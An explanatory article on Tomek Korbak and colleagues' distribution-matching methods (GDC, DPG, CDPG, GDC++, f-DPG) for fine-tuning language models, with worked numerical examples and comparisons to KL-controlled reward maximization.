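# Fine-tuning language models without forgetting: Tomek Korbak's distribution matching papers

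## The problem of forgetting and the target distribution

Distribution matching is a method for fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further to change its output. The developer first defines the probability distribution that the finished model should have, then trains the model to reproduce it. Tomek Korbak, then a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, worked on the method in 2021 and 2022 with Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman of Naver Labs Europe, an industrial laboratory in France. They wanted to change one property of a model's output without changing its other abilities.

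Developers often have a pretrained model and a program that can check any text the model produces, but no collection of correct texts to train on. For example, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, trained a small model on Python functions that all compiled, but only 56% of the functions it then wrote would compile. A single call to Python's standard library can test whether a function is valid code, though this checks only its syntax and doesn't run it. The open question is how to use such a check to improve the model without damaging its other abilities.

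### Rewards and forgetting

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. The base model is the pretrained model before fine-tuning, and a(x) is the probability it assigns to text x. The policy is the model being trained, which starts as a copy of the base model, and π(x) is the probability it assigns to x. The scorer, b(x), returns 1 if x meets the requirement and 0 otherwise.

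The obvious way to use a scorer is as a reward in training, an approach called reward maximization. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for this, samples texts from the policy and adjusts the policy's parameters to make each text more probable, in proportion to its reward. Texts that pass become more common, and the average score rises.

The objective is only the average score, so nothing keeps the policy close to the base model. A policy that writes only passing texts earns the maximum of 1, whether it writes a million different texts or repeats the same one. In practice, policies trained this way lose fluency and variety, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Korbak argues in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), that better rewards would not prevent this. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest average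 score would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tied.

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues used REINFORCE to train the small, 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, rewarding it for texts containing the word "WikiLeaks". The base model produces such texts at most about once in ten thousand. One output of the trained model begins "A Trump administration officials threatened to WikiLeaks and WikiLeaks vice president" and then repeats "committee chair" until it reaches the limit of 40 tokens. All five samples that the paper prints for this policy end up repeating those two words, but they all contain "WikiLeaks", so they all earn the reward.

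The usual remedy is KL-control, which subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the base model. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 for melodies and molecules, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues brought it to language models in 2019. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π, a),

where β is a weight that the developer has to choose. In their paper on code, Korbak and colleagues objected that this method has no explicit notion of what the best policy would be; a year later they worked out the distribution that the penalty implies.

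KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping them generally changes its value, because the average is taken over texts from the first distribution. If p is the distribution we want the policy π to have, the forward KL, KL(p, π), averages over texts from p and is large when the policy gives low probability to texts that are common under p. The reverse KL, KL(π, p), averages over the policy's own texts and is large when the policy produces texts that are rare or impossible under p.

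### Where the papers came from

Much of the machinery predates Korbak's internship at Naver. In September 2019, in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) multiplied an ordinary language model by a second factor that depends on features of the whole text. They fitted this factor to training data, hoping to learn more from small datasets. That December, a follow-up, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019), introduced Distributional Policy Gradients (DPG), an algorithm that trains a policy to match such a product. The follow-up already distinguishes between training a policy to maximize a score, which tends to concentrate it on a few sequences, and training it to produce each sequence in proportion to its score. All the later work rests on this distinction.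 The experiments were tiny, using strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a fixed pattern.

A year later, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied the idea to a real language model, GPT-2, under the name Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). Developers could now choose target values for the features instead of having to match them to a dataset. A pointwise constraint must hold for every text, while a distributional constraint must hold for a given share of texts. NAVER LABS Europe's plain-language account, *debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control*, adds a hybrid case that combines the two, such as requiring all texts to be about sports and half of them to mention a woman. A reward cannot encode the requirement about half the texts, because it scores one text at a time.

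Korbak joined this line of work in 2021. The paper on compilable code, from June of that year, was the first to apply GDC outside natural language. The first of his two main papers, *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. An events page by NAVER LABS Europe (2021) lists it in December 2021 under an earlier title that ended "with Distributional Policy Gradients". The second, posted in June 2022 and presented at NeurIPS, is the source of the "committee chair" sample.

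Both papers reuse the earlier method for specifying a target, the proof that the target is unique, and the basic training algorithm. The ICML paper added targets for models that respond to an input, such as translators and summarizers, and Conditional DPG (CDPG), a version of the algorithm that can train these models. The NeurIPS paper added a theoretical comparison with reward maximization. It also added a term from reinforcement learning that reduces noise in DPG, and the variant with this term is called GDC++.

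Korbak describes each author's contribution in his thesis. He proposed the initial idea for the ICML paper, developed it with his three co-authors and wrote the draft. All four settled the idea and direction of the NeurIPS paper together. Korbak wrote most of the text, while Dymetman wrote the part on rewards that depend on the policy's own parameters and Elsahar wrote the part that measures noise. Korbak ran most of the experiments for both papers, with Elsahar's help. Dymetman is the only author who worked on the whole series, from the 2019 papers to *disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), a software toolkit built around these methods. Korbak has since moved on to AI safety. *Tomek Korbak*, his profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, lists him as working at OpenAI, where he monitors language model agents for misalignment.

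### A requirement on every text

Usually a great many distributions meet a given requirement. GDC chooses the one that departs least from the base model, which means the p with the smallest KL(p, a). When the requirement applies to every text, the answer has a very simple form:

P(x) = a(x) · b(x).

P gives each passing text its probability under the base model and each failing text zero. This makes P an energy-based model, a function that assigns every text a non-negative score. The scores no longer add up to 1, so P is not yet a distribution. Dividing each score by their total, the partition function Z, gives the target distribution p(x) = P(x)/Z.

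Suppose a model could write only four texts, of which two pass.

| Text | Base probability a | Scorer b | P = a · b | Target p = P/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Here Z = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Text 3 is three times as likely as text 4 under both the base model and the target. In general, p preserves the relative frequencies of passing texts because it is the base model's distribution conditional on passing.

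It takes one line to show that nothing else comes closer. Let c be any distribution that puts all its probability on passing texts. On those texts a(x) equals Z · p(x), and substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(c, a) = KL(c, p) − ln Z.

The last term is the same for every c, and KL(c, p) is zero only if c is p itself. So p is the unique minimum, and its divergence from the base model is −ln Z, which for the four texts is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. The divergence is 1.90 nats for a policy that always writes text 3, and 1.75 nats for one that splits its output evenly between texts 3 and 4. All three have an average reward of exactly 1, so average reward alone does not distinguish them.

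The order of the arguments matters in this definition. If it used KL(a, c) instead of KL(c, a), every distribution c that meets the requirement would be infinitely far from the base model a, because a gives some probability to texts that have zero probability under c. No distribution would then be closer to the base model than any other.

In this case, Z is also the base model's pass rate, as Korbak and colleagues point out in their paper on code. Their model passed 56% of the time, so its target is only 0.58 nats from the base model. For a word that appears in one in ten thousand texts, the distance is 9.2 nats. No method can fully satisfy the requirement while staying closer to the base model than the target does.

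The "committee chair" text passes its scorer, so the target p does not exclude it. Its probability under p is its base probability divided by Z, which multiplies it by ten thousand or more, but the base model gives those forty tokens so little probability that the result is still negligible. The target stays fluent because the base model is fluent, without any separate reward for good English. It also has the base model's faults. Among Python functions that compile, the share that do the wrong thing is the same in the target as in the base model.

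For models that respond to an input, Korbak and colleagues define a separate target for each input c, with P_c(x) = a(x|c) · b(x, c). In one of their tasks, the scorer returns 1 only if every number word in an English sentence, such as "two", appears as a digit in the French translation. The pass rate differs from one sentence to the next, so each input has its own Z.

### A requirement on a proportion

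Multiplying by b(x) cannot make half of all texts mention a woman, because it removes failing texts altogether. A distributional constraint needs a gentler adjustment, and the solution again has a fixed form:

P(x) = a(x) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)).

Each φᵢ is a feature, typically 1 if the text has some property and 0 if not, though it can also be a graded score from a classifier. Each λᵢ makes its feature more common if positive and rarer if negative.

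If a feature occurs in 10% of the base model's texts and should occur in 50%, its odds must rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so every text with the feature needs nine times its original weight. That gives exp(λ) = 9 and λ = 2.20. The scores now add up to 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. After division by this total, each text with the feature is five times as likely as before, and each text without it is a little over half as likely. The relative frequencies within each group do not change. KL(p, a) is 0.51 nats.

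The uniqueness argument carries over with one change. For this form, ln(p(x)/a(x)) equals Σ λᵢφᵢ(x) − ln Z, and its average under any distribution c that meets the constraints depends only on the required proportions, which are the same for every such c. It follows that

KL(c, a) = KL(c, p) + KL(p, a),

and once more c = p is the only minimum. Khalifa and colleagues take this result from a 2004 tutorial by the information theorists Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields. They call it the Pythagorean identity, since the divergences add up in the way that squared lengths do in a right-angled triangle. It assumes that at least one distribution meets all the constraints together. The practical benefit is that the base model and the requirement settle the target between them, with no weight like β left to tune.

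The pointwise case is a limit of the formula for proportions. In the example above, a required share of 90% gives λ = 4.39 and a share of 99% gives 6.79. At 100%, λ becomes infinite and the distribution becomes the one defined by a(x) · b(x). For hybrid requirements, where some of the λs would grow without bound, Khalifa and colleagues cap them and report that the approximation is good enough.

With one yes-or-no feature, λ follows from the odds, as above. When several features tend to occur together, making one more common changes how common the others are, so finding the λs requires a numerical search. GDC draws a large batch of texts from the base model once and gives each text x the weight exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)). The weighted share of texts with a feature estimates how common that feature would be under the target for those λs. GDC adjusts the λs by gradient descent until the weighted shares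 approach the required ones, recomputing the weights at each step without generating new text. Korbak and colleagues used 10,240 texts for this in the NeurIPS paper. In the 10% example, a batch of that size holds about 1,024 texts with the feature and 9,216 without, and giving each text with the feature a weight of 9 makes the two groups equal in total weight.

The fit can be unreliable for rare features. If a feature occurs once in ten thousand texts, a batch of this size contains about one example, so the estimate depends on that single text. The stopping rule is also loose. Khalifa and colleagues end the search once the squared gap between the weighted and required shares falls below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points for a single feature. A target meant to have a feature in 50% of texts may therefore have it in only 41%, even before policy training begins.

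### Why the target cannot simply write

Scoring a text under P is easy. One runs the base model to get a(x), then multiplies it by the result from the scorer or the features. The ratio of two texts' scores is the ratio of their target probabilities, so one can compare them without knowing Z.

Generating a text from p is harder, because a language model needs a probability for each next token and the scorer evaluates only finished texts. In the pointwise case, the correct next-token probability is the base model's probability multiplied by the chance that the base model would go on to produce a passing text after adding this token, divided by the same chance before adding it. Computing those chances exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

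One can still sample from p by drawing complete texts from the base model and discarding those that fail. This is exact, and for the Python model it takes fewer than two draws per usable function. But Korbak and colleagues note that it suits interactive code completion badly, because the model must finish writing each function before the filter can be applied. The number of draws needed also grows as 1/Z. Khalifa and colleagues put the rate of "Wikileaks" in GPT-2's output at 8 in 100,000, which means about 12,500 draws for each text kept. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which approach a distribution through many small random changes, would eventually reach p, but Khalifa and colleagues found that they can be extremely slow and that it is hard to know when they have converged. GDC and both of Korbak's papers therefore do the extra computation once, during training, by fitting an ordinary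 token-by-token policy to p.

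## Training a model to match the target

Distributional Policy Gradients (DPG) moves the probabilities of the policy π toward those of the target p by reducing the forward KL divergence, KL(p, π), in small steps. This divergence is an average over texts sampled from p, which are hard to obtain.

### From a divergence to a weight

The forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(p, π) = Σ p(x) · ln p(x) − Σ p(x) · ln π(x).

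Only the second sum depends on the policy, so lowering the divergence means raising the average log-probability that the policy gives to texts from the target. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Each training step should then move the parameters along

Σ p(x) · ∇ln π(x).

Minimizing the forward KL is ordinary language model training, with texts from p as the training data. The reverse KL would not work when every text must meet a requirement, because it is infinite whenever the policy can produce a text that p rules out.

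One could collect texts from p by filtering and train on them directly. Khalifa and colleagues tried this for the word "amazing". They generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word. The fine-tuned version that best predicted held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its output, and versions that used it more often tended to overfit. The researchers took this as a hint that the model itself has trouble meeting such a requirement while staying close to the original GPT-2, but the small number of training texts may also have contributed to the low share.

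DPG needs no texts from p. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(x) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over the policy's own texts, a device known as importance sampling:

Σ p(x) · ∇ln π(x) = Σ π(x) · [p(x)/π(x)] · ∇ln π(x).

Since p(x) = P(x)/Z, the bracket equals P(x)/π(x) divided by Z. Z is the same for every text, so leaving it out only changes the step size. Each update then samples a text x from the policy and raises its log-probability with weight P(x)/π(x). Both P(x) and π(x) are easy to compute. REINFORCE has the same form, with the reward in place of the weight.

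The table continues the four-text example, in which Z is 0.2. It shows the weights for the policy at the start of training, a policy that has drifted from the target, and a policy that matches it exactly.

| Text | P | Weight at the start (π = a) | Drifted policy | Weight for the drifted policy | Weight at the target (π = p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | never sampled |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | never sampled |
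| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

On the first step, DPG's weights are the same as REINFORCE's rewards. The drifted policy passes 80% of the time, but it writes text 3 fifteen times as often as text 4, when the target ratio is three to one. REINFORCE would still give both texts a reward of 1, and text 3 would get most of the reinforcement because it turns up more often. DPG gives text 4 five times the weight of text 3, which pushes text 4's probability back up. Once the policy matches the target, both passing texts have a weight of Z. The average update is then zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and equal pushes on all of them cancel out.

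The same rule applies to requirements on how often a feature appears. To raise a feature from 10% of texts to 50%, the first step gives texts with the feature a weight of 9 and all other texts a weight of 1.

Parshakova and colleagues could check the update directly because they could sample from the target for their simple binary strings. They trained one set of policies on these samples and another with DPG. On test data, the DPG policies' average cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was less than 2% higher than that of the policies trained on target samples.

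### Where the samples come from

The derivation assumes that the samples come from the policy, which changes after every step. Parshakova and colleagues began this way and had trouble getting training to converge, partly, they thought, because the source of samples kept changing. They then sampled from a separate model, the proposal q, which they kept fixed for a while. The same algebra works with q in place of π, and the weight becomes P(x)/q(x). The proposal only has to be able to produce every text that the target can.

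At first, q is the base model. For a requirement on every text, P(x)/q(x) then equals b(x), so the first round amounts to training on the base model's passing texts. If q never changed, almost every sample would fail a rare requirement and get zero weight. For a word that appears in one text in 10,000, only about one in five batches of 2,048 would contain a passing text.

The proposal therefore has to improve along with the policy. Parshakova and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the policy whenever the policy predicted held-out data better. GDC has no held-out data, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate KL(p, π) and KL(p, q) from the samples and replace q only when the policy is closer to the target. They call this version KL-adaptive DPG. Both estimates need Z, which is the average of P(x)/q(x) over texts from q:

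Σ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = Σ P(x) = Z.

The algorithm keeps a running average of this estimate over the whole of training.

Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which occur in roughly one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. Training converged much more slowly with a fixed proposal, and the gap was larger for rarer words. Changing the distance measure used to decide when to replace q made little difference.

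### A separate Z for each input

Leaving Z out of the update is harmless when there is only one target, but a translation model has a different target, with its own Z, for every sentence it translates.

Suppose the base model meets the requirement half the time for one input and once in 200 attempts for another. The weights P_c(x)/π(x|c) average 0.5 for the first input and 0.005 for the second, so the first has a hundred times as much influence on the update, even though the training objective counts both equally. Dividing every weight by the same constant Z preserves this ratio, so the update is biased towards inputs on which the model already does well. A model that could match every target perfectly would still learn to do so, but a small model has to compromise between inputs, and the bias makes it favour the ones it already handles well.

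Conditional DPG (CDPG) removes this bias by estimating Z separately for each input. In their conference slides, Korbak and colleagues describe a training step as choosing an input, defining its target and moving the model towards that target. The full loop in the ICML paper is as follows:

1. Draw 32 inputs from a training set of 5,000.
2. Sample outputs from the current policy for each input: 64 for code, 32 for translation and summarization.
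3. Compute P_c(x)/π(x|c) for every output. The average over an input's outputs is the estimate of its Z.
4. Shuffle all the outputs and train on them, dividing each weight by the estimated Z for its input plus a small constant.

The small constant prevents division by zero when none of an input's outputs pass. Unlike KL-adaptive DPG, CDPG has no separate proposal. Each run has 1,000 rounds, and each round uses 2,048 outputs for code and 1,024 for the other tasks.

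To test whether the separate estimates matter, Korbak and colleagues also trained models with a single running average in place of the individual Zs, a version their charts label "DPG". It did far worse on translation. The paper shows translations of five randomly chosen sentences, and four of CDPG's meet the requirement to write numbers as digits, compared with one of DPG's. On summarization, DPG was worse on every measure, and its divergence from the target began to rise again after about 500 rounds. The two versions were much closer on code generation, especially when the requirement was that the code compile.

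Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference to how much Z varies between inputs. Relative to its average, Z varies less for the code tasks than for summarization, so a constant approximates it better for code. The explanation fits the mathematics, but they plot this variation for only three tasks and leave out translation, where the gap was also wide.

Z has also caused trouble in much larger models. *FlowRL* (2025) describes a related distribution-matching method for training models to reason, in which a small network predicts Z from the model's internal representation of the prompt. In *GFlowRL* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues found from the log of one FlowRL run that the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. When they replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%, so the predictions apparently didn't help. Their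 method estimates Z from the answers already sampled for each prompt, much as CDPG does, but it averages the logarithms of the weights instead of the weights themselves. This would not work for CDPG's targets, because a failing output has a score of zero, and zero has no logarithm.

### Subtracting a baseline

Even when the average update is right, the update from any one batch is noisy. In the four-text example, the pushes at π = p cancel only on average, and each sample still pushes its own text up. Reinforcement learning has a standard remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from every reward. In GDC++, Korbak and colleagues use Z as the baseline, so the weight becomes

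P(x)/π(x) − Z.

This leaves the average update unchanged. The subtracted part, averaged over the policy's texts, is

Z · Σ π(x) · ∇ln π(x) = Z · Σ ∇π(x) = Z · ∇(Σ π(x)) = 0.

The first step holds because the gradient of log π(x) is ∇π(x)/π(x). The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Since P(x) = Z · p(x), the new weight equals Z · (p(x)/π(x) − 1). It is positive for texts that the policy generates too rarely and negative for texts that it generates too often. At the start of the example, the four weights are −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. For the drifted policy, they are −0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0.8. Text 3 has weight 0 because it already has its target probability of 0.75. When the policy matches the target, every sample has weight zero, so the noise disappears too.

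The usual baseline in reinforcement learning is the policy's average reward, which changes as the policy changes. In the example it is 0.2 at the start, 0.8 for the drifted policy and 1 at the target. The average DPG weight is Σ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Z, which is 0.2 in all three cases. Z can therefore be estimated from samples pooled across all of training, while the average reward must be re-estimated after every update. When the samples come from a proposal q, the baseline becomes Z · π(x)/q(x), and the same proof applies.

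Korbak and colleagues tested the effect of batch size with the word "amazing". With batches of 256, GDC++ reached 50% satisfaction after 1 million samples, and GDC without the baseline never did. With batches of 2,048, GDC++ needed 4 million samples. The smaller batches took about twice as many updates (roughly 3,900 against 1,950) but only a quarter as many samples, which matters because generating text is slow.

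They also measured the variance of the gradient directly on two tasks, with three random seeds each, and found that the baseline lowered it on both. The baseline helped less at their standard batch size of 512, where GDC++ ended with "amazing" in 69% of its texts and GDC in 65%. The main results have no error bars, so a four-point difference on one task is weak evidence that the baseline helps, but GDC's failure at a batch size of 256 is hard to explain by chance.

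Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) also use a baseline in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, which applies distribution matching to models that write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. For each sample, the baseline is the average weight of the other samples for the same prompt. The sample's own weight must be left out because the proof above holds only if the baseline does not depend on the sample.

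### How training fails and what it costs

If a requirement is so rare that no sample in a batch meets it, every P(x) in the batch is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. GPT-2 produces "Wikileaks" in 8 of every 100,000 samples, so at first only about one in 24 batches of 512 samples contains a passing text. The problem shows up as a pass rate and an estimate of Z that both stay at zero.

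For models that take an input, this problem arises separately for each input. In the translation task, only 0.6% of the base model's outputs passed. With 32 samples per sentence, more than 80% of sentences would have no passing translation in the first round and would contribute nothing. A sentence with exactly one passing translation would get an estimated Z of 1/32, or about 3%, which is five times the average pass rate. CDPG's correction is therefore crude at first and improves as more of the policy's outputs pass.

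Training can also go wrong when a few samples have huge weights. If the policy in the four-text example gave text 4 a probability of only 0.0005, the text's weight would be 100. Most batches of 256 would miss the text entirely, and a batch that included it would cause a sudden spike in the size of the gradient and a large change in the parameters. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the weights for this reason, and Liu and colleagues limit outliers in a similar way. But a cap weakens the push on texts the policy produces too rarely, which need it most. A maximum weight of 10 would cut the average push on text 4 to a tenth of its proper size.

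A poor estimate of Z distorts the baseline and the reported distance from the target. The estimate depends on the number of samples and on how close the proposal is to the target, so it is least reliable early in training and for rare requirements. Impossible values are a clear warning sign of a poor estimate. The NeurIPS paper's table of final results lists a divergence of 0.00 nats from the target for the policy trained with KL-control for the word "WikiLeaks", although only 68% of the policy's texts contain the word. Every text from the target contains it, so the true divergence is at least −ln 0.68, or 0.39 nats. The table also lists 0.00 for an untrained model on one of the hybrid tasks, although that model does not meet the requirement. Small differences in this column are therefore unreliable.

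In both of Korbak's main papers, each run took about five days on two Nvidia V100 GPUs. A standard run in the NeurIPS paper generated about 2.3 million texts of up to 40 tokens. Most of the compute goes to generating new texts throughout training, one token at a time, and scoring each with both the base model and the policy. The finished policy runs without the scorer or the base model and generates text as fast as the base model. The official code is in a repository named *Generative Distributional Control*, with separate folders for the original GDC paper, CDPG and the comparison with reward maximization.

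## Matching a distribution compared with maximizing a reward

DPG's update has the same form as REINFORCE's, with weights in place of the reward. In the NeurIPS paper, Korbak and colleagues showed that DPG nonetheless does not maximize the average of these weights, and that KL-control, which its inventors presented as reward maximization, also matches a target distribution.

### The target inside KL-control

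Plain reward maximization rates all policies that write only passing texts equally, and the KL penalty breaks the tie. For a reward r(x) and a penalty weight β, exactly one distribution is best:

p_z(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z_β,

where Z_β is the total of a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this formula in 2019 without deriving it. The proof by Korbak and colleagues writes out the reverse KL between the policy and p_z:

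KL(π, p_z) = Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/a(x)) − (1/β) · Σ π(x) · r(x) + ln Z_β

= ln Z_β − (1/β) · [average reward − β · KL(π, a)].

The expression in brackets is the KL-control objective. Since β and Z_β do not depend on the policy, raising the objective is equivalent to lowering the reverse KL to p_z. This remains true when the policy can represent only some distributions, as is the case for any real language model.

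In the four-text example, the base model passes 20% of the time. Setting β = 1 multiplies the weight of each passing text by 2.72, so passing texts make up 40% of p_z. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the share is 97%. Text 3 stays three times as likely as text 4 in both cases. At β = 0.2, the objective is 0.68 for the GDC target, 0.65 for an even split between texts 3 and 4, and 0.62 for a policy that always writes text 3, although all three policies have the same average reward.

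The value of β says little about the pass rate to expect. For a word that occurs in one of every 10,000 texts, β = 0.2 gives a target with the word in only 1.5% of texts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conversion for a desired pass rate μ and a base model that passes at rate Z:

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − Z)/Z).

A target pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same β therefore sets different target pass rates for these two base models.

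### Why DPG does not maximize its own weights

One can move the KL penalty inside the reward, which then becomes r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/a(x)). This reward depends on the policy. Changing the parameters changes how often the policy writes each text, and also what each text earns, so the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

∇ Σ π(x) · R(x) = Σ π(x) · R(x) · ∇ln π(x) + Σ π(x) · ∇R(x).

REINFORCE computes only the first part of the gradient. This is enough for KL-control because the second part equals −β · Σ π(x) · ∇ln π(x), which is zero because the probabilities π(x) always sum to 1. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

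DPG's update has the same form as the first part, with R(x) = P(x)/π(x), but here the second part is not zero. It equals −Σ P(x) · ∇ln π(x), which exactly cancels the first part. The average of P/π is always Z, so gradient ascent on it would not change the policy. DPG lowers the forward KL by following only the first part. The average weight P/π should stay flat while training succeeds, whereas a flat average reward under REINFORCE would mean that training had stalled.

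### How much more general is distribution matching?

In his thesis, Korbak describes reward maximization with a KL penalty as a special case of distribution matching, which he calls "strictly more general". As an example of a goal that a reward cannot express, the NeurIPS paper gives the requirement that half of all texts mention a woman. This is correct for plain reward maximization, because rewarding texts that mention a woman pushes their share towards 100%.

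The claim is too strong for KL-control. If the reward is Σ λᵢφᵢ(x) and β is 1, then p_z is proportional to a(x) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)), which is the GDC target. For example, if 10% of the base model's texts have a feature, a reward of 2.20 for that feature gives KL-control a target in which half of the texts have it. More generally, if P gives a positive score to every text the base model can write, KL-control with the reward β · ln(P(x)/a(x)) has the same target as GDC.

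GDC adds a way to work out the reward from a stated proportion. The reward needed depends on the proportion the base model starts with, since a reward of 2.20 raises 10% to 50% but raises 30% to 79%. Dymetman's formula does this conversion for a single yes-or-no requirement, but overlapping features still need GDC's numerical search.

KL-control also differs in how it handles hard requirements, since it would need a reward of minus infinity to give failing texts a probability of exactly zero. Kruszewski and colleagues proved that p_z approaches the GDC target p as β shrinks, and Dymetman added that the forward KL, KL(p, p_z), also goes to zero. In the four-text example, it is 0.03 nats at β = 0.2. Even when the targets are nearly the same, KL-control minimizes the reverse KL to its target while DPG minimizes the forward KL, and this matters a great deal in training.

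### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies evidence about what people want, and p_z is the posterior. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and p_z is the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Statisticians often approximate a posterior by fitting a simpler distribution with the lowest reverse KL, a technique called variational inference. KL-control fits a language model to p_z in the same way.

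This reading splits fine-tuning into two steps, choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and either step can fail on its own. A poor reward gives the wrong target, however well the policy matches it. Even when the target is good, poor training can leave the policy far from it. The same reading also covers filtering, which is another way to sample from the posterior.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that the divergence must explain KL-control's success, because reward maximization degenerates without a KL penalty, while GDC works well by minimizing a divergence without maximizing a reward. This shows that good results don't require reward maximization, but not that every divergence works equally well.

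They also consider the objection that a user who wants a translation may care only about the single best one. They reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. They concede that their account cannot yet explain why average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL(π, a) in experiments by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

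Korbak ends his thesis by saying that this view and the methods built on it are far from a satisfactory solution to alignment, even for current models. A single reward may be unable to represent people who disagree, and annotators in two studies he cites agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. It is also unclear from these methods how people could judge the output of systems more capable than themselves. On honesty, he notes that the reinforcement learning objective doesn't train a model to report uncertainty that matches its actual error rate, and that doing so might require feedback on a whole distribution of answers. This requirement resembles GDC's proportions, but the thesis doesn't develop a method for it. His remaining open problem is how the various ways of approximating a target differ, which researchers know little about.

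### What the direction of the KL changes

If the policy can match the target exactly, the forward and reverse KL are both zero there, so they have the same best policy. Otherwise, they rank the available policies differently. The table compares two poor policies from the four-text example with the GDC target.

| Policy | Pass rate | Reverse KL, KL(π, p) | Forward KL, KL(p, π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes text 3 | 100% | 0.29 nats | infinite |
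| Untrained base model | 20% | infinite | 1.61 nats |

Reverse KL penalizes leaving out text 4 only slightly, while forward KL penalizes the omission heavily but gives little penalty for including failing texts. A policy of limited ability therefore tends to concentrate on part of the target when trained with reverse KL. Training with forward KL tends to make it cover all the texts the target allows, along with some that the target excludes.

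Dymetman shows both effects in a model small enough to compute exactly. The model generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. With β = 0.2, KL-control puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on a single sequence. The policy with the lowest forward KL keeps its variety but passes only 39% of the time, slightly more than the base model.

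The policy's limited ability only partly explains the collapse. Dymetman also tried a policy that could remember the first token and so could match the target. It also collapsed at small β, because the strong early push towards sequences that pass led it to a narrow solution first. Starting from a policy trained with a larger β reduced the problem considerably.

### Other divergences

Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

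D_f(π, p) = Σ p(x) · f(π(x)/p(x)).

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended DPG to the whole family of f-divergences. Its algorithm, f-DPG, samples texts from the policy as before and weights each one by −f′(π(x)/p(x)), where f′ is the derivative of f. Forward KL gives the DPG weight p/π, and reverse KL gives the KL-control update. The next table shows the weights for three kinds of text, shifted by a constant so that a text with the correct probability gets zero.

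| Divergence | Text the target forbids | Text the policy writes 100 times too often | Text the policy writes 100 times too rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | −∞ | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.92 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under forward KL, one rare text can dominate a batch, and under reverse KL, the penalty for forbidden texts has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, avoids both extremes. Total variation's weights depend only on whether a text is too common or too rare, so they jump between −0.5 and 0.5 even when the policy is nearly right.

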